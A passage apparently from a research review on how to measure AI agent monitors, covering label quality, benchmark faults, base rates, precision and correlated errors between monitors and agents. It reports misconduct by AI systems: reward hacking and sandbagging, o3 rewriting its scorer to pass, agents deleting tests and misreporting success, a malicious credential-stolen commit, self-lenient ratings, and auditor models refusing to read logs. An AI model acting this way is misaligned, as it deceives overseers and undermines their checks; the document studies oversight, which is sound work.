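The advantage over the Python judge probably comes from the narrow questions and ready-made formulas. Researchers could test this by extracting the facts once and combining them in Python. With the same formulas, Python would have to give the same verdicts. The baseline missing from the main results, in which the model extracts facts and then reaches its own conclusion without a solver, comes close to this test. Without it, the results don't show how much of the gain is due to formal logic. For VitaBench,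 the appendix also lists a language model called an "aggregator" among FormalJudge's components, which suggests that a model helped produce the final verdict there.

The paper also describes the design as immune to persuasion because the verifier uses only facts from actions and observations and ignores explanations. This is true of Z3, which doesn't process prose, but a language model supplies many of Z3's facts. The appendices list the agent's final answer and intermediate reasoning among that model's inputs, which is unavoidable for a question such as whether the agent admitted a problem. If the agent's wording misleads the model, Z3 will derive the wrong verdict from false facts, even though its logic is valid. Narrow questions may make such mistakes rarer, but only an experiment can measure by how much.

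Zhou and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their statement of limitations, which describes the system more accurately than the word "immune" does. They attribute the remaining errors mainly to the language model, which sometimes breaks the request down wrongly or misreads the trajectory, and they say formal verification alone cannot solve the problem.

### Labels from models and labels from people

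Model-made labels are common in this field. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes LLM judges as the dominant way of scoring agent safety benchmarks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) admits to using the practice it criticises in one of its own benchmarks. People labelled 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on human scores labelled the other 39. The researchers say that for most of the benchmark, the score measures agreement with that model, and that the alternative was to have no benchmark. Disclosing this is a reasonable way to handle model labels, because readers know what the score means. The paper also reports that software flipped some human decisions while loading them, so human labels need checking too.

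Human review can make model labels much more credible. For *ATBench* (2026), two people reviewed every trajectory and a third settled disputes. The reviewers changed only five verdicts of safe or unsafe, but among the unsafe trajectories they made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or how the agent failed. Contract-based auditing depends on such details because it has to identify which clause an agent broke.

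Reviewers also have to decide how to handle unclear cases. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), the judge model matched 202 of 210 labels on which three people agreed. The researchers left out the six trajectories on which the people disagreed. This is a fair test of clear cases, but a deployed monitor will also encounter unclear ones.

### When evaluators disagree

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how much the choice of labels matters. Two agents, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, handled 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench under four arrangements of safeguards, with three attempts each. That produced 2,160 conversations, which Im scored in four ways:

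- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer key.
- An LLM judge reads the conversation and the tool calls.
- The same judge reads them together with the company's policy.
- A simple program checks only whether the agent changed any data and whether the task called for a change.

The LLM judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. A judge can therefore be consistent and still be a poor substitute for the benchmark's scoring.

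To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the answer key. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing data. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the final human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

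| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Program that checks for changes | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The LLM judge, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, did little better than a rule that approves everything. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the airline's policy protected. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

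The simple program also caught all 11, but it was almost certain to, because Im counted a forbidden change only where the agent had changed data in a task that called for no change, which is what the program looks for. A fairer test is all 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The program caught 24 of these. In most of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

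The human labels on policy compliance were also unreliable. At first the two labellers agreed on 65% of conversations. After they met to clarify the criterion and separately labelled that question again, they agreed on 74%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.31, compared with 0.69 for whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Im therefore declines to rank the evaluators on policy compliance, which is sensible.

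Contract monitors are supposed to judge policy compliance, but two people with the same policy can disagree about whether an agent complied because the question is underspecified. Im's labellers eventually counted a conversation as compliant if the final state obeyed the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes. ContrAgent's audit of τ²-bench runs counted breaches during the run as violations, so the two studies could label the same run differently even if both labelled it carefully.

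Labels can also be wrong because the record was incomplete before anyone read it. Im tested a safeguard in which a model checked each proposed change, but the software gave the model a shortened record. In one conversation, the shortened record left out the status of an order, so the model repeatedly rejected a legitimate request. Im found a similar fault in the software that prepared records for the human labellers and fixed it before they started labelling.

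### Faults in the tests

Even a benchmark that scores the outcome depends on its simulated tools working correctly. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested this assumption for 34 tools in four benchmarks. They turned each tool's documentation into a contract that specified when the tool should refuse a request and what it should change. They then checked the tools against the contracts, mostly by running the tools but in one benchmark by reading the code. They confirmed seven defects in the tools and one fault in how a benchmark grades its results.

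MedAgentBench, the medical-records benchmark, is the clearest case. When an agent submits a change to a record, the tool returns a message that the change was "accepted and executed successfully", but the record stays the same. The benchmark's paper documents this as a deliberate simplification, but the agent isn't told. The grader then uses the success message as evidence. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure how often agents sent correct requests, not how often they changed records. This could also distort a test of a monitor. A careful agent that reread the record would find its change missing and might submit it again, and the monitor could flag the repeat as misconduct even though the benchmark caused it.

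In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the documentation allows an agent to add data only to an active phone line, but the code that checks this had been disabled. No reference solution triggers the defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences that do, one for each task whose reference solution uses the tool for adding data. The benchmark gave all 1,120 full marks, but failed all of them once the researchers repaired the tool. A monitor that flagged these violations would be right, but would be scored as wrong against the benchmark's original results. Because the researchers built the sequences themselves, the number doesn't indicate how often agents do this in practice.

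They also checked all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data, and at least five did not behave as documented. For example, a cancelled calendar event still appeared in the calendar's listings. The true number could be higher because the automatic checker misses many defects. It missed 33 of those the researchers planted in real tools, usually because none of its test calls triggered them. Its flags were more reliable. All 25 that it raised on planted defects were correct, although it also flagged two of five harmless cases chosen to look like defects.

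Reference answers and scoring programs have faults too. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that test how well AI systems apply written rules. In one of them, PolicyGuardBench, a monitor must judge whether an agent's trajectory breaks a policy. The benchmark contains 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. On its stricter test set, any monitor that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of 11,545 labels wrong. That is about 0.5%, so these conflicts alone would not overturn a large difference between monitors.

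Other faults had larger effects. In a benchmark on tax calculations, the program that generated the answer key did not replace negative amounts with zero as instructed, which made 27 of 300 answers wrong. One gave a refund of $387 when following the instructions would have given a tax bill of $703. In another tax test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

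Xiao and Cai also found a reference program that reached the right total by counting a taxpayer's father twice and leaving out the taxpayer. A model-written monitor could similarly give the right verdict on every test case while using the wrong rules.

Much larger audits need a model to read the tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of those on safety and alignment, the highest share of any field. These figures depend on the model's own labels. When an earlier model, Opus 4.6, was tested on three benchmarks with lists of known faults, only 41–58% of its findings strictly matched the lists. The true precision is probably higher because the lists were incomplete, and a hand review of 11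 findings outside one list confirmed eight. It is safe to conclude that many safety tasks have serious faults, but 42.2% is a rough estimate.

Maintainers can repair such faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 led to repairs, which the benchmark's maintainers released as version 2.1. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so a study has to name the version it used.

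### Whether the cases resemble real use

A test can have correct labels and working tools but still contain the wrong cases, as with the monitor whose miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% in AISI's tests. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that before researchers treat a measured miss rate as evidence about deployment, they need a separate argument that the test cases resemble those the monitor will encounter there.

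Guo and colleagues offer part of such an argument for the tasks in Deceivers. They gave agents ordinary requests, removed wording that explicitly pressured them, and used obstacles that occur in everyday work, such as missing files and broken tools. This makes the situations believable, but they aren't representative because all 200 tasks contained an obstacle.

The mix of tasks can change the results even within one benchmark. In Im's conversations without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline cases but only 0.8% of retail cases. The airline tasks often tempt the agent to break a rule, while few retail tasks require it to refuse anything. A shop that wanted to know how a refund monitor would perform could compare the test cases with its own logs on refund size, conversation length, how often tools fail and how customers phrase their requests. It should also list the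 kinds of misconduct that the test leaves out.

### Who should label the cases

Labels should come from outcomes or from people. For the refund monitor, the payment system's records can show which card received the money. It may take a person who knows the business to judge whether an approval referred to this refund or an earlier one. At least two people should label such cases separately, seeing the policy but not the monitor's verdict. The study should report how much they agreed before they discussed their differences.

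Raw agreement can overstate how consistently people label runs. Suppose two members of staff label 100 refund runs and each finds 20 bad ones, but only 12 are the same. They also agree that 72 runs are fine, so their overall agreement is 84%. Two people who each picked 20 runs at random would agree on about 68%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.5. Between them, the staff marked 28 runs as bad and disagree about 16 of those. The shop should clarify its policy before it uses these labels for scoring.

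No labeller should also be the judge, but Claude-4.5-Opus filled both roles on VitaBench. The model that wrote the contract shouldn't label cases either, because it may repeat its own misreading of the policy. Models can still help people review cases. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two LLM judges reviewed 150 trajectories that benchmarks had scored as failures, and two groups of people labelled the same trajectories without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's labels. If researchers can't get human labels for every case, they can have people label a random sample and report the rest of the score as agreement with a named model.

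## What an error rate shows

Accuracy can be misleading even when the labels are correct. Suppose a company's agents produce a million trajectories, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that never flags anything is right about the other 999,900, so its accuracy is 99.99%. A second monitor catches 98 of the 100 harmful trajectories and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is lower, at 99.0%, although it is clearly more useful. Accuracy counts missed harms and false alarms equally, so when harm is rare, it depends almost entirely on how the monitor handles harmless trajectories.

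### From error rates to flags

Four separate rates describe the second monitor better.

| Measure | Formula | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful trajectories ÷ all trajectories | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Miss rate | harmful trajectories not flagged ÷ all harmful trajectories | 2 ÷ 100 = 2% |
| False alarm rate | harmless trajectories flagged ÷ all harmless trajectories | 9,999 ÷ 999,900 = 1% |
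| Precision | harmful trajectories flagged ÷ all flags | 98 ÷ 10,097 = 0.97% |

The monitor raises 10,097 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Precision follows from the other three rates. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

For half its flags to be correct, the monitor could raise only 98 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless trajectories, a rate of about 0.0098%, or one in 10,200. Reducing the misses would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful trajectories but kept its 1% false alarm rate would still have a precision of only 0.99%.

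The same monitor looks very different at other base rates.

| Share of trajectories that are harmful | True flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 50 | 19,600 | 9,800 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 490,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Many benchmarks are close to the last row. When Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on R-Judge, 97% of its flags were correct, but more than half of the records were unsafe. Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe records. If its error rates stayed the same but only one record in 1,000 were harmful, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

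Measurements of the base rate in real use are therefore valuable. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that the tests were converted. At a base rate of 2%, two-thirds of the example monitor's flags would be correct. But a base rate applies only to one definition of harm and one kind of work. Agents that steal from a payment system are presumably much rarer than agents that exaggerate their success.

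It also matters whether an error rate is measured per action or per run, because a monitor with a low false alarm rate per action can still raise false alarms in too many runs to be usable. Suppose a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless runs with 200 actions.

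### AI auditors on labelled transcripts

Hall and Thompson's test of AI auditors, published in October 2026, used transcripts from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). The dataset has 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,676 with behaviour of interest and 1,014 without. METR warns that these proportions do not meaningfully measure the base rate, because its staff searched for suspicious runs and deliberately produced others.

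The main categories were reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a task or its scoring instead of doing the work as intended, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. METR's monitors gave each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Scores above a chosen threshold count as flags, and lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At that false alarm rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

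Hall and Thompson reran these tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to assess the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have solved this, but they stayed close to METR's so that the results would be comparable. That was reasonable for their purpose, but in deployment a refusal to read a harmful transcript is a miss, and a study that leaves refusals out will make a monitor look better than it is.

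OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, at the 5% setting, Hall and Thompson found detection rates of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging. The dataset's 103 examples of reward hacking arose without prompting. In one that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. The sandbagging cases, however, were mostly synthetic. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back, and another model then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. METR describes many of these cases as obvious and had found no natural examples of the most severe kinds. The sandbagging figure therefore mostly reflects agents acting on instructions, and sandbagging that an agent chose for itself could be harder to spot.

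According to OpenTools, the auditors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. This ratio depends on how common misconduct is as well as on the auditor. An auditor that catches 98% of bad trajectories and flags 5% of good ones would produce it if about 3% of trajectories were bad. If only one in 10,000 were bad, the same auditor would raise about 510 false alarms for each real catch.

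A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it may not be available. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. Its best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking, where 1 is perfect. AUC combines performance at every threshold, including many that would produce more flags than reviewers could handle, so it can't replace the error rates at the threshold someone plans to use.

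Measuring a low false alarm rate also requires very accurate labels. The dataset includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless but nobody reviewed, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled runs and appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6%. METR avoided this problem by reporting results only for reviewed runs.

The arithmetic supports Hall and Thompson's view that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misconduct is, provided the misconduct is fairly common. The share of trajectories that a monitor flags includes false alarms, so an estimate of the base rate has to remove them:

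base rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

A small error in the assumed false alarm rate can greatly distort an estimate of how often rare misconduct occurs. Suppose an analyst believes the example monitor's false alarm rate is 1%, but it is really 1.1%. If 2% of trajectories are harmful, the analyst will estimate 2.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 0.01% are harmful, the analyst will estimate 0.11%, about eleven times the true rate.

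### An investigation without error rates

Hall and Thompson present METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example of why AI auditing is unavoidable. The investigators had so much to read that OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. They used about $400,000 in computing credits. Hall and Thompson then list METR's own warnings about the work and ask how the investigators could know that their AI's output was truthful.

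METR had no measured error rates, but it did find individual mistakes. One analysis agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. Another summarised an episode in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description. The summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then had a further agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the concern.

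The analysis agents picked out a few interesting passages for people to inspect. Checking those passages gives some idea of the agents' precision but little idea of how much the agents missed. To estimate the miss rate, people would have to read a random sample of what the agents passed over, which would be slow because the transcripts are so long. They could still sample shorter stretches and check whether the agents overlooked anything important in them.

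METR used random samples for other questions. In one sample of 30 agents, nine had received work assigned by a single coordinating agent. That is 30%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples.) METR wrote that a "significant fraction" of agents had received such orders, and the sample doesn't support a much more precise claim.

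### The monitor and its reviewer

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), deals with the monitoring that AI companies do after their internal agents have acted. The monitor flags activity, and human reviewers judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do. Tests therefore need to cover the monitor and the reviewers together.

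Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many reach a person, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misconduct.

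GovAI recommends that companies report:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring sends to human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a company might face, since the second and third figures are uninformative otherwise.

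Suppose a monitor flags 98% of synthetic attacks, filters pass 80% of those to reviewers, and reviewers escalate 70% of the attacks they see. Together, the three stages catch about 55% of attacks. If the system covers only 90% of the agents' work, and attacks are just as likely in the other 10%, the figure falls to 49%. The 98% is accurate for the monitor, but a company that published only that figure would greatly overstate how many attacks its oversight catches.

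GovAI's recommendations omit the false alarm rate, which matters because false alarms use up reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, the 10,097 flags in the first example would take one person about 42 working weeks. If reviewers had time for only 1,000 flags chosen at random, they would see about ten of the 98 real cases. Reviewers may also become less careful when they see a hundred false alarms for every real case, so a fair test would mix the synthetic attacks with a realistic number of false alarms.

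Filters exist partly to reduce this burden. If a second check on the flagged trajectories also flagged 98% of the harmful ones and only 1% of the harmless ones, about 96 real flags and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. But this calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, and two language models may well be fooled by the same trajectory.

### How many cases a claim needs

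A monitor with no misses in a test may still miss some harmful cases. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent harmful cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 200 cases, it is 1.5%, so a monitor that misses three in every 200 harmful cases would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, so a study needs about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss to support a miss rate below 0.1%, or about 4,700 if it has one miss.

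These bounds make some perfect scores much less impressive. In Xiao and colleagues' replay, the monitor caught all 14 unsafe runs by GPT-5 and all three by o1. Even if those runs were independent, the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate would be 19% on GPT-5's runs and 63% on o1's.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. In the first example, half the flags would be real only if the false alarm rate were about 0.0098%. To support a rate that low, a monitor would need to read more than 30,000 harmless trajectories without a false alarm. Zero false alarms on METR's 1,014 reviewed harmless runs would give an upper bound of 0.3%, about 30 times the required rate.

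Scores between the extremes also have margins of error. If a monitor catches 90 of 103 cases of reward hacking, or 87%, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to 92%. Two monitors that score 85% and 90% on a set of this size may be equally good.

### The eleven backdoors

Small samples matter even more when a study compares two methods. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) tested whether a small trusted model could find hidden faults in code if the code followed stricter conventions. Gemma 4 e4b, an open model that runs on an ordinary graphics card, reviewed a synthetic Python project of about 500 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted 11 backdoors into the project, all specified by Winninger.

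The project existed in two versions that behaved identically before the backdoors were added. The constrained version stated exactly what type of data each function accepted and returned, used stricter automatic checks, and kept the rules the code had to obey next to the code. Winninger also tested the reviewer with and without output from a small program that looked up documentation. The table shows how many backdoors the reviewer found and what share of its findings were correct.

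| Version of the code | Without the documentation tool | With the documentation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6 of 11 (precision 100%) | 9 of 11 (precision 100%) |
| Constrained | 9 of 11 (precision 88.9%) | 10 of 11 (precision 95.7%) |

The paper's main result is that recall, the share of backdoors found, rose from 54.5% to 90.9%. That is only four more backdoors, from six to ten out of 11. If the two results came from separate samples of 11 backdoors, Fisher's exact test would be the usual way to compare them. Chance alone would divide the successes at least this unevenly about 15% of the time (p ≈ 0.15).

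Both results came from the same 11 backdoors, however, so a paired test, which uses only the backdoors whose outcome changed, is more suitable. Four went from missed to found, and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (½)⁴, or 0.125. The reviewer initially missed only five backdoors, so even a perfect score of 11 would have given p = 0.0625. With that baseline, 11 backdoors were too few for the experiment to reach the conventional 5% level however well the method worked, so the result doesn't show that the constraints are useless.

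Neither test accounts for variation between runs. Winninger ran each arrangement once, with settings that always choose the model's most likely next token. An earlier prompt, tried on eight backdoors, gave the opposite result. The reviewer found five in the unconstrained code without the tool and four in the constrained code with it. Winninger then switched to a procedure that asked several narrow questions about each function. Changing a prompt's wording can apparently matter as much as changing the code, so the experiment needs several prompts as well as more backdoors.

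The breakdown by type of backdoor weakens the result further. Among the types in the original set of eight, the new procedure found six backdoors in the unconstrained code without the tool and seven in the constrained code with it. The other three gains came from three backdoors added later, all of which broke a project-wide rule. In one, a function gave correct results only for sorted input, although the rules in the constrained version allowed any order.

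For these three, the reviewer may not have seen the rules in the unconstrained version. According to one passage of the appendix, the reviewer received the files containing the rules, but according to another, it received only the function's code. Winninger acknowledges that the comparison mixes the benefit of the constraints with the benefit of having the rules close at hand. A fairer comparison would give the reviewer the same rules in both versions.

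The precision figure is also hard to generalize, because the test project had 11 backdoors in 500 lines, far more than ordinary code. In a large project with one backdoor or none, even a few false findings per thousand lines would outnumber the real ones. Winninger calls the experiment preliminary and plans to use a larger reviewer, more runs and real vulnerabilities. The experiment shows that a small model can find some backdoors when given the relevant rules, which is a good reason to run the larger test.

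### Many runs of the same few tasks

All the bounds above assume independent cases. Trajectories from the same task usually aren't independent, because the agent encounters the same files, tools and opportunities to cause harm each time. If a monitor misinterprets one task, it may miss every harmful run of that task.

A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is:

effective cases = n ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

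Here *n* is the number of trajectories, *k* is the number from each task, and ρ measures how alike the monitor's results are within a task. ρ is 0 if results from the same task are no more alike than results from different tasks, and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a study has 3,000 harmful trajectories, 100 from each of 30 tasks, and ρ is 0.2. This is equivalent to about 144 independent cases. If the monitor catches all 3,000, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 2%, compared with 0.1% if the trajectories were independent. If ρ is 1, the study has the equivalent of only 30 independent cases, and the bound is nearly 10%.

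METR's 10,919 transcripts come from 403 tasks in 86 families of similar tasks, an average of 27 transcripts per task and 127 per family. Transcripts are also grouped by agent model, and METR used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its roughly 1,500 prompted sandbagging runs. If those runs were independent, a detection rate of 78% would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. More runs of that model would narrow the margin but wouldn't show how other models sandbag.

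The right unit for measuring sample size depends on the question. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) looked for a relationship between how long a task takes people and how easy it is to monitor an agent doing it. It found no very convincing correlation and lists its small and undiverse set of tasks as a major limitation. More runs of each task wouldn't have solved this, because every run of a task has the same human completion time. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, one team of auditors examined ten models to identify those that another team had trained to hide their abilities. The paper concludes that ten models and one team are too few to estimate detection rates, but that the exercise was useful for exposing weaknesses in the methods.

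One way to account for trajectories being grouped by task is to resample whole tasks. The researcher draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, includes all the trajectories from each task drawn, and recalculates the miss rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the miss rate. This doesn't work if the monitor missed nothing, because every resample will also have a miss rate of zero. In that case, a cautious researcher can apply the 3 ÷ n rule, using the number of tasks as n.

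### The figures a study should report

A study should report both error rates at a stated threshold, with intervals that account for grouping, and calculate how many flags to expect at a realistic base rate. The threshold should be the one people intend to use, and researchers should choose it before they look at the held-out test cases.

Suppose a test of the refund monitor at the shop's chosen threshold finds that it misses 12 of 400 bad refunds (3%) and flags 10 of 5,000 good ones (0.2%). The 400 bad refunds come from 80 different scenarios, so the researchers resample whole scenarios to get a confidence interval for the miss rate. The shop handles 50,000 refunds a month and, judging by past payment disputes, about one in 1,000 is bad. At these rates, staff should expect about 150 flags a month, about a third of them for refunds that are actually bad.

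Ten false alarms are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Even if the good refunds are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.37%, or between 50 and 180 false flags a month. The shop should also repeat the calculation for a lower base rate, because past disputes may not be a good guide to what an agent will do. If one refund in 10,000 is bad, staff will see about 105 flags a month, and only five will be for bad refunds. The shop can then decide whether its staff have time to read every flag, counting any bad refund whose flag nobody reads as a miss.

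## Whether the monitor fails independently of the agent

A second monitor makes the system safer only to the extent that it catches cases the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad refunds. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same refund 1% of the time. If they always miss the same refunds, the joint miss rate stays at 10% and the second monitor adds nothing.

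Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between these cases. If both monitors have miss rate *m*, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then:

joint miss rate = m² + φm(1 − m)

When φ is 0, the misses are independent, and when it is 1, they are identical. If the miss rate is 10% and φ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 4.6%, more than four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

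When an agent tries to follow the rules, the violations left for its monitor to catch are the ones the agent failed to avoid. If the monitor shares the agent's misunderstandings, it will miss more of these violations than a test on other agents' misconduct would suggest.

A monitor and an agent can share a fault in several ways. For example, a customer might forward an old email in which a manager approved a different refund, and the agent might treat it as approval for this one. If the model that wrote the contract interprets the policy as loosely as the agent does, the contract may accept any earlier approval. If the model that runs the monitor resembles the agent, it may misread the email in the same way. And if the agent itself writes "manager approved" in the log, even an unrelated monitor will pass the refund. A study therefore has to examine how the agent is related to the model that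 wrote the contract and the model that runs the monitor, and whether the agent writes the record the monitor reads, because removing one source of shared error leaves the others.

### Leniency towards one's own output

The link to the operator is fairly easy to test, because researchers can show a model the same action in different ways. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one format, a model wrote code and rated it in the same reply. In another, it rated the code when the user asked in a follow-up message. In the baseline, the user supplied the code in a new conversation.

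In the main test, models wrote patches for software faults, and the software's own tests determined which patches worked. AUC here is the probability that the monitor rates a working patch above a failing one. It was 0.99 when the monitor rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up message, and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. Misordered pairs therefore rose from about one in 100 to about one in nine. Ratings rose most for the patches that failed, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch.

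When the patches came from another model, AUC stayed at 0.99 in every format. Developers often test monitors on stored transcripts, so they could measure 0.99 for a monitor that would score only 0.89 on its own model's work. The paper's text and a figure caption list different models as the monitor in this comparison, so it may involve two monitors. The comparison between conversation formats doesn't have this problem.

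The effect also appeared in judgements about safety. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when they had just written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when asked after it had leaked them itself. Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the effect.

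Khullar and colleagues say developers can avoid these failures fairly easily by moving the transcript to a new conversation. However, their tasks were short and included few naturally occurring cases of severe misconduct. A monitor in a new conversation may also still depend on the agent in other ways. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol agents adopted the perspective of the agent under review while reading transcripts of other runs. Hall and Thompson leave open whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

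### Monitors compiled to fixed code

A fixed program applies the same test whichever model acted, so compiling a monitor removes this bias from its operation. The exception is a program that takes inputs from a language model while the agent runs, as in VeriGuard.

The bias can return when the same model both writes and reviews the rules. A compiled monitor is code, and Khullar and colleagues found that models are worse at telling good code from bad when they have just written it. They didn't test monitor code, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Still, if a model writes a contract and then approves it in the same conversation, its approval is weak evidence that the contract is right.

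The author can also misread the policy the same way the agent does, even if it isn't lenient. The program will then allow the agent's mistake every time, whereas an LLM judge might catch it in some runs. People can correct the program's rules before the first refund, but only if someone outside the author's conversation reviews them.

### Whether different model families are independent enough

Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes give little support to the assumption that choosing an agent and a monitor from different developers makes their errors independent enough.

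*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. That baseline is low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a monitor that makes the same mistake as the agent won't catch it, whatever the cause.

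In a second dataset of 349 models, pairs gave the same answer to 42% of the questions that both got wrong. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Two strong models from different companies may therefore be less independent than two weak ones.

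Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine judges from seven model families overlapped. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for trajectories from the same task, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

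Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. This comparison is rough because there were only two same-family pairs, but the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Ambiguous sentences explain part of the overlap, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

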